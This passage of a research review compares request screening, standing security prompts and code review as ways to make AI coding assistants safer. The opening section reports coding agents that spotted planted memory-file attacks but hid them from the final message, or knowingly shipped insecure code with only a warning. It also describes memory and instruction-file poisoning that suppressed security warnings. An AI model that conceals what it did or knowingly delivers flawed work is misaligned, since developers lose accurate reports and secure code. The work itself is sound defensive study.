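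Agents vary greatly in how much they disclose. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, planted project instruction files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it wrote that it had added no extra checks, as the file instructed, and warned that malformed input could cause an error. OpenCode, running two other models, mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in the final message in only four of them.

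Agents also make the opposite mistake of warning about a problem without fixing it. When Deng and colleagues re-ran tasks that had led to vulnerabilities, the vulnerability came back in 434 runs. In 90 of these, the agent had recognised the risk and still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a code comment.

A screen can avoid both mistakes because it can notify the author before the coding model starts and doesn't depend on that model to report what it changed.

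### Adding a constraint or changing the design

For the WHERE clause ticket, one added sentence is enough: "Use a placeholder for every value the user types." This sentence doesn't contradict anything in the ticket, so the assistant can add it, tell the author and continue.

Deng and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that adding instructions works for this kind of ticket but not for tickets that require the flaw. They added a request for production-ready code to the original prompts. That request is much vaguer than a constraint a screen would add, but its effect still depended on where the flaw came from.

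| Origin of the vulnerability | Came back with the original prompt | Came back with "production-ready" added |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut taken for a demo | 13 of 42 runs | 5 of 42 runs |
| A protection the user never mentioned | 16 of 66 runs | 4 of 66 runs |
| An insecure instruction | 1 of 12 runs | 3 of 12 runs |

Twelve runs are too few to show that the addition made insecure instructions worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

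The assistant should therefore replace a required flaw instead of adding a sentence that contradicts it. For the northern office, it could propose this version and wait for the author to accept it:

> Add a customer search to the northern office's page. Send whatever the user types in the box to the database as a query parameter.

The author sees what has changed and can object, and the corrected ticket is safe to copy.

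Constraints have drawbacks too. Vulnerability hints have had mixed effects on security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that coding agents produced fewer correct solutions even when they were told the right weakness. A mistaken constraint can also remove something the feature needs.

The prompts in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) are meant to limit this. They tell a model to pick the security requirements that apply to a task, explain why it left out the others, and state how to verify each one it keeps. They also require the model that writes the code to preserve the behaviour the task specifies.

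### Asking the author

A constraint or a new design can't supply a fact that only the requester knows, such as which customers each office may see. Requesters often leave out security requirements they could have stated. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched them code with an AI assistant. None put security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant vulnerability in the interview.

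Nobody appears to have measured whether clarifying questions make code more secure, but there is good evidence that they help with correctness. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software issues and let a model ask questions before a coding agent started work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full issue. The table covers 250 issues. Clariti is a small model that the researchers trained to ask better questions.

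| Who asked the questions | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6 | 0 |

Clariti's questions recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. Asking more questions did not reliably help. Only about 37% of the questions from Clariti and GPT-5 were about missing information that the full issue contained. When the researchers trained Clariti without a reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of issues, barely more than with no questions. People can usually supply an error message or a version number, but they usually can't describe the software's internal state.

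Questions about flagged requests could place a considerable burden on real developers. With Granite Guardian 3B's error rates and an assumed base rate of 5%, a screen would flag about 84 of every 1,000 requests. Asking three questions about each would mean about 250 questions, roughly three quarters of them about acceptable requests. Developers would soon mind this, which tests with simulated users wouldn't show.

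*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) presents an assistant that works much like a screen. A small classifier labels each request as clear enough or not, and a second model generates questions about the unclear ones. In the user study, people preferred this assistant's final answers to an ordinary assistant's in about 80% of cases. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show whether the code was safer.

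*AM-Bench* (2026) reports that coding agents rarely ask for clarification when a task leaves its constraints unclear, so the screen would probably have to raise the question itself. It could usefully follow the instructions for the questioning agent in *SWE-Clar* (2026), which are to read the existing code first, raise one decision at a time and avoid a general questionnaire. For the customer search, "The orders page shows northern staff only northern customers. Should this search do the same?" would be a better question than "What are your security requirements?"

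The question should also make the secure answer the easiest one to choose. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) found that developers using AI assistants put convenience ahead of security, but that explicit security instructions could change this. If the request's author doesn't reply, the assistant can apply the stricter rule and say so.

### Sending the code to stricter review

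When a request invites a flaw or doesn't mention a safeguard, the flag is partly a guess about code that doesn't exist yet, so it makes sense to wait for the code and check it before bothering anyone. The reviewer can also use the flag to decide what to look for.

Changing a model's instructions may be enough to make its review stricter. Steinberg and Gal had language models review their vulnerable code changes both as a senior engineer and as an attacker trying to write a working exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 21.6% of the vulnerable changes with the engineer instructions and 3.0% with the attacker instructions. With the attacker instructions, Gemma 4, a small open model, caught 88.4% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly rejected 4.6% of 608 changes that open-source projects had accepted. Each Gemma review cost about a tenth of a cent, so a team could review everything this way and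 use flags only to decide where people should spend their time.

Relying on code review is a poor response to a ticket that specifies an insecure design, such as one that says "exactly as typed". The model would write code that everyone expects to be vulnerable, the reviewer would reject it, and the ticket would still need correcting. Unflagged requests should not get a lighter review than before, because screens miss so many insecure designs.

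### Overrides and records

Some flags will be wrong, and others will correctly identify a weakness that the company has good reason to accept. Different people should decide whether to override the flag in each case, but nobody appears to have tested rules for who may do so.

The ticket's author can safely dismiss a flag that the ticket itself shows to be mistaken, such as one on a request to prevent SQL injection. Whoever is responsible for the data or system at risk should decide whether to accept a real weakness. The ticket's author may not be able to judge the danger, especially on services where people without programming experience build applications. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that such users may struggle to spot vulnerabilities. The ticket's author may also be the attacker, as in Steinberg and Gal's scenario, so a sentence in the ticket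 such as "security has approved this" should not override the flag.

An override should cover one case and expire. The ticket for the old warehouse printer might leave this record (an invented example):

```
flag:         outdated encryption protocol (TLS 1.0)
decision:     allowed, for the warehouse printer only
decided by:   head of warehouse systems
reason:       the printer supports nothing newer
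condition:    printer stays on the warehouse network
review:       June 2027, or when the printer is replaced
```

The assistant should not save this as a general preference for TLS 1.0. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* describes a case where a stored preference stopped Gemini from warning about dangerous code, so one saved exception could weaken security in later tickets unrelated to the printer. If the team keeps exceptions in a project instruction file, it should review changes to that file as carefully as changes to code, as Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend.

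Records of accepted flags are useful too. They should include the original wording, the new wording and the test that shows the flaw is gone, so that a later developer doesn't change the code back to match an old copy of the ticket. Together, the records of accepted and overridden flags give the team a rough measure of the screen's precision. Busy people sometimes override correct flags, so somebody should re-read a sample of the overrides before counting them all as false alarms.

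## Is screening better than a standing security instruction or a check on the finished code?

Instead of screening, a team could send the same security guidance with every request, or check the code after the model writes it. Both are simpler because neither requires deciding which requests are insecure. A screen is worth adding only if it prevents security flaws that these measures miss, or prevents the same flaws with fewer resources.

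### One sentence of advice

The simplest standing security instruction is a one-line reminder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested one on coding agents. Its 450 tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities, and the specifications never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the program works and whether a known attack on it succeeds. Four models attempted every task with the specification alone, and again with an added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The table shows percentages of all tasks.

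| Model | Working programs | Working and secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 |

For three of the models, a one-sentence security reminder added 16 to 22 percentage points with almost no loss of working programs. Most tasks still ended without a secure, working program. The reminder did little to prevent information leaks or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address of the attacker's choosing. Preventing these requires a policy that the reminder doesn't supply, such as which addresses the server may contact. The rule that northern staff see only northern customers is the same kind of policy.

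A reminder to write secure code helps some models much more than others. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, the study that introduced BRACE, found that a general request for secure code raised the average share of safe programs from 21.8% to 84.3% for six recent commercial models. Four small open models reached only 33.9% with a similar request. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that a generic hint substantially helped all three agents it tested on standalone backend code, whereas Urmi and colleagues found no consistent reduction in weaknesses with two older models. A team should therefore test a reminder on its own coding model before building anything more elaborate.

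### Longer standing instructions

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, tested a fuller instruction. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six web applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. It built each one twice, from prompts that were identical except that one ended with a section of security requirements. The requirements were the same for all six applications and included parameterised queries, password storage and a list of addresses the server may fetch from. Andročec examined all twelve programs with static analysers, with tools that probe a running application, and with manual tests.

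The programs built without the section had 51 confirmed problems, and those built with it had 24. The section reduced the number in every pair, and all 13 problems rated critical or high were in programs built without it. One of these programs would fetch any web address a user supplied, which allowed server-side request forgery. The flaw was removed or reduced in the matching program built with the section. A standing instruction may therefore help with this weakness if it names the defence, which the one-sentence reminder did not do.

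The study compared two versions of each of only six applications, and Claude built each version once, so some of the difference may be chance. If the section had no effect, though, the version with it would do better for all six only about one time in 64. Andročec was the only person who judged the findings, and no shared test suite checked that both versions of an application worked equally well.

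*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automatically produces a standing instruction from a coding model's failures. A language model first writes harmless Python tasks based on 25 common weakness types, and the system keeps the tasks where the coding model's answer triggers a Semgrep warning. It rewords these tasks repeatedly, favouring versions on which the model often fails, until it has about 80,000 prompts. A language model then revises the instruction over several rounds, using Semgrep's findings as feedback.

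On new tasks, the resulting instructions reduced the rate of flagged programs by up to 48%, depending on the coding model, and about as many programs still passed their functional tests. The instructions also helped on 203 tasks adapted from real SWE-chat sessions, which were not used to write them. The process runs once per model. The paper reports an average cost of $150, but its figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million would come to $750.

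The main doubt about these results is that Semgrep both shaped the instructions and scored the code. Some of the gain may come from code that avoids the patterns Semgrep flags without being safer, especially since Semgrep's results are so often wrong. The comparison with ordinary security prompts is also rather weak, since the prompt labelled "secure" specifies only production code with debugging turned off. Two weaknesses, code injection and missing authentication, did not improve. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication needs broader design decisions than a single-file program can reflect.

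### Guidance chosen for the task

Longer instructions aren't necessarily better. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents increasingly specific guidance on the same 27 Python tasks. All three agents used the same model, Qwen3.6, and attempted each task five times at each level of guidance.

| Guidance | Working but vulnerable programs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
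| One-line reminder | 25.3 |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2 |
| Only the principles relevant to the task's weakness | 23.3 |
| The relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7 |
| Guidance written for the task | 6.9 |

The differences among the first four rows could be chance. Guidance clearly helped only when it stated where in the code a protection belongs. For the customer search, that might mean replacing "validate all input" with "send every value typed into a search box to the database as a parameter". Someone who already knew each task's flaw wrote the most specific guidance, whereas a screen would have to identify the flaw and write the guidance itself. Even the best weakness predictor in the BRACE study often missed the right weakness.

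Adding more guesses about weaknesses to the prompt does not solve the problem. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* reports that the share of safe programs peaked when the prompt described three to five weaknesses. With 100 weaknesses, it fell below 40% for C++.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tests a cross between a standing instruction and a screen. Its author, Pedro Farinha, had already written a manual of security requirements. Before the model writes any code, a server matches the wording of the task against this manual and returns the requirements that seem to apply. The server does this for every task and never flags or blocks one.

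Farinha first tried it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 59 Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge. The number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance. A language model judged the test results, and for two tasks it marked every security test as passed even though the program had not run.

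The other benchmark, BaxBench, attacks running applications, so its results don't depend on a judge. Its own security reminder names the weaknesses that its tests check for. BaxBench's developers call this reminder unrealistic and use it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. The table shows the results for 28 applications written by Claude Opus 4.5.

| Guidance | Worked | Worked and were secure | Secure share of those that worked |
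|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| BaxBench's reminder | 27 | 23 | 85% |

Farinha emphasises the last column, where the requirements, written without knowledge of the tests, match the reminder. But the rise from 65% to 86% represents only one more usable application, because five fewer applications worked. The reminder produced six more usable applications than no guidance. In two further runs, where a coding agent wrote the applications with different web frameworks, the requirements gave 15 and 16 usable applications, compared with 16 and 18 without guidance. With so few applications, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

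Six applications that had worked without guidance failed with the requirements. In four of them, the code was stricter than the tests expected. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Farinha argues that such tests penalise good security. The requirements did somewhat better when he reran the agents' programs with more realistic passwords, keys and card numbers, but he chose those values after seeing the results. Some of the strictness could also break a real product, for instance by rejecting a request that contains an unexpected field.

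BaxBench's published results for the same model suggest that a perfect weakness predictor might add little. Averaged over 14 programming environments, 56.1% of applications worked and were secure with no reminder, 66.1% with a generic reminder, and 68.6% with a reminder that named the tested weaknesses. Knowing every weakness in advance therefore gained only 2.5 points over the generic reminder. Among working applications, 85% withstood every attack with the specific reminder, compared with 78% with the generic one, but fewer applications worked.

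This seems to contradict the large effect of specific guidance in *PRECEPT*. The difference may arise partly because Guo and colleagues count only flawed programs that work, so a program that the guidance breaks does not count against it. Qwen3.6 may also need more help than Claude Opus 4.5 to turn general advice into the right check.

### What a screen could add to an instruction

A system has to read the task to give task-specific guidance, but it doesn't have to flag the task as insecure. BRACE sends its predicted weaknesses to the coding model for every request. On BaxBench, the share of Gemma-4-31B's applications that worked and were secure was 33.8% with no guidance, 37.3% with a general request for security and 42.2% with BRACE. Because this approach flags nothing, developers don't have to deal with false alarms. Irrelevant guidance can still do harm, so the guidance has to be chosen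 carefully, but that doesn't require sorting requests into secure and insecure ones.

Saving compute is a weak argument for a screen, because a screen needs its own model call, while a standing instruction adds at most a few hundred tokens to a request. That call takes little compute, though, since the published timings imply that BRACE's risk analysis took about 6.5 seconds per task on one graphics card.

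A screen could save money when the guidance is expensive to send. Farinha's server returned 45,000 to 76,000 characters per task, which is probably more than 10,000 tokens, and the agent often read only part of this. Sending such guidance only with flagged requests would save most of that cost and avoid any loss of function in the other requests. But a screen with Granite Guardian 3B's recall would withhold the guidance from more than half of the insecure requests. If a reminder is cheap and rarely breaks anything, it makes more sense to send it with every request.

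The case for screening is strongest when the ticket requires the flaw, because a standing instruction to write secure code then contradicts the ticket. Ma and colleagues found that security guidance worked least well when the requested functionality conflicted with good security practice. For these requests, guidance reduced vulnerable code by a net 12 percentage points, and up to 19% of the programs were secure without guidance but vulnerable with it. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since the researchers compared separate random attempts. The guidance for these requests also reworded the specification, so rewriting a ticket doesn't guarantee secure code either.

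Even when the model resolves the conflict safely, the author may not get what they wanted. One task in the BRACE study asks for a C++ program that copies a sentence of 21 characters into a space for 10 and then prints the copy. Any program that does exactly this overflows the space. With BRACE's guidance, the model wrote a safe program that copied only what would fit, so it printed just the first nine characters. A screen could have prompted the author to check whether the size was a mistake.

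A standing instruction might provide the same benefit if it included a line such as "If the request requires a weakness, stop and tell the author." The coding model would then do the screening itself, at almost no extra cost. This may not be reliable, because agents differ so much in what they disclose, but it is worth trying before paying for a separate screen. It would probably help with only a small share of requests, since Deng and colleagues traced very few vulnerabilities to insecure instructions.

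### Reviewing the finished code

A check on the code can catch a flaw whether it came from the ticket, the model or chance. Steinberg and Gal tested how well language models do this. They built 199 vulnerable changes to web applications, each from three ordinary-looking tickets, and confirmed each vulnerability by running an attack. They then asked models to approve or decline each combined change.

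Each model reviewed the changes as an engineer and as a penetration tester, a specialist who looks for weaknesses by trying to break in. In the tester role, the model had to write out a concrete attack and decline the change only if it judged that the attack would work. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable changes that each model caught.

| Reviewer | Engineer, change only | Engineer, whole codebase | Penetration tester, change only |
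|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40.2 | 29.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.9 | 91.5 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 86.9 | 82.4 |

Gemma, a small open model, caught more in the role of a penetration tester than any of the four larger models did in the role of an engineer who sees only the change. The tester role did not help every model equally, and GPT-5.4 did better as an engineer with access to the whole codebase. That access made Gemma worse, which the researchers attribute to the extra text drawing its attention away from the change. Semgrep flagged 43.7% of the same changes.

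As a penetration tester, Gemma had an overall false-alarm rate of 4.6%, but the rate ranged from none of 75 changes in each of two open-source projects to 9 of 75 in another. A team would therefore have to measure the rate on its own code. The researchers counted all 28 changes that Gemma declined as false alarms because the projects had accepted them, but a few may have contained real flaws. They did not report false alarms for the larger models. They caution that Gemma is not ready for production use and that they did not test it against an attacker trying to get past a penetration tester.

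A recall of 88% with 4.6% false alarms is not directly comparable to Granite Guardian 3B's 43% and 6.5% on requests, because the two models were looking for different things. If a coding model writes vulnerable code from an acceptable ticket, a reviewer that approves the code has made a mistake, but a screen that passed the ticket has not. Kang and colleagues also used close copies of the insecure requests as their harmless examples, while Steinberg and Gal took harmless code changes from different projects than the vulnerable ones. Precision would also differ, because code changes may be vulnerable much more often than requests are insecure.

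One kind of check is rarely enough. Of the 75 problems that Andročec confirmed, only static analysers found 28, only tools that probe the running application found 24, and only manual tests found 11. More than one method found the other 12. The most serious flaw, a signing key written into the code, let an attacker forge any user's login token, and only a manual test showed that the attack worked.

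### Comparing all three

No published study seems to have compared a screen, a standing instruction and an independent code check on the same tasks. The BRACE study comes closest. Four small open models wrote code for tasks designed to elicit vulnerabilities, and a trained classifier judged the results. With a general request for secure code, 33.9% of programs were safe. When each model wrote a draft, looked for flaws in it and repaired them, 54.9% were safe. With BRACE's guidance before coding, 91.2% were safe.

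This comparison doesn't show that reading the task works better than checking the code, because the reviewers also differed. Gemma-4-31B predicted the weaknesses for BRACE, while the much smaller coding models reviewed their own drafts. BRACE also doesn't flag anything, so the comparison doesn't measure the effects of false alarms, and these scores don't show whether the programs worked.

Einstein and colleagues combined a standing instruction with a code check. Whenever Semgrep flagged a program, the model received the line numbers and tried again. A few retries with the optimised instruction left fewer tasks with flagged code than 30 retries with any of the ordinary prompts. This result suggests that good guidance can reduce the work left for a later check, although Semgrep's errors affect this result too.

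A fair test of all three methods would include both ordinary and insecure tickets, use the same model to read the tickets and review the code, and measure how many features are secure and working and how much time people spend on flags. Until someone runs one, the table below has to rely on separate studies and some judgement about which flaws each checkpoint is suited to catching.

| Checkpoint | What it can see | When it acts | What it costs | Flaws it suits |
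|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing security instruction | Nothing, since the text is the same for every request; the coding model has to apply it | While the model writes the code | A few hundred tokens per request, a possible one-off cost for optimising it, and sometimes lost features | Invited flaws and common unmentioned safeguards |
| Screen | The request and any project context the team supplies, but not the new code | Before the model writes the code | One model call per request, plus people's time spent on flags | Required flaws, and missing rules that only the author can supply |
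| Check on the finished code | The change, often the whole codebase, and the running program if the check includes tests | After the model writes the code | From about $0.001 to $0.20 per model review, plus rewriting and any manual testing | Flaws the model introduces by itself, and flaws spread over several requests |
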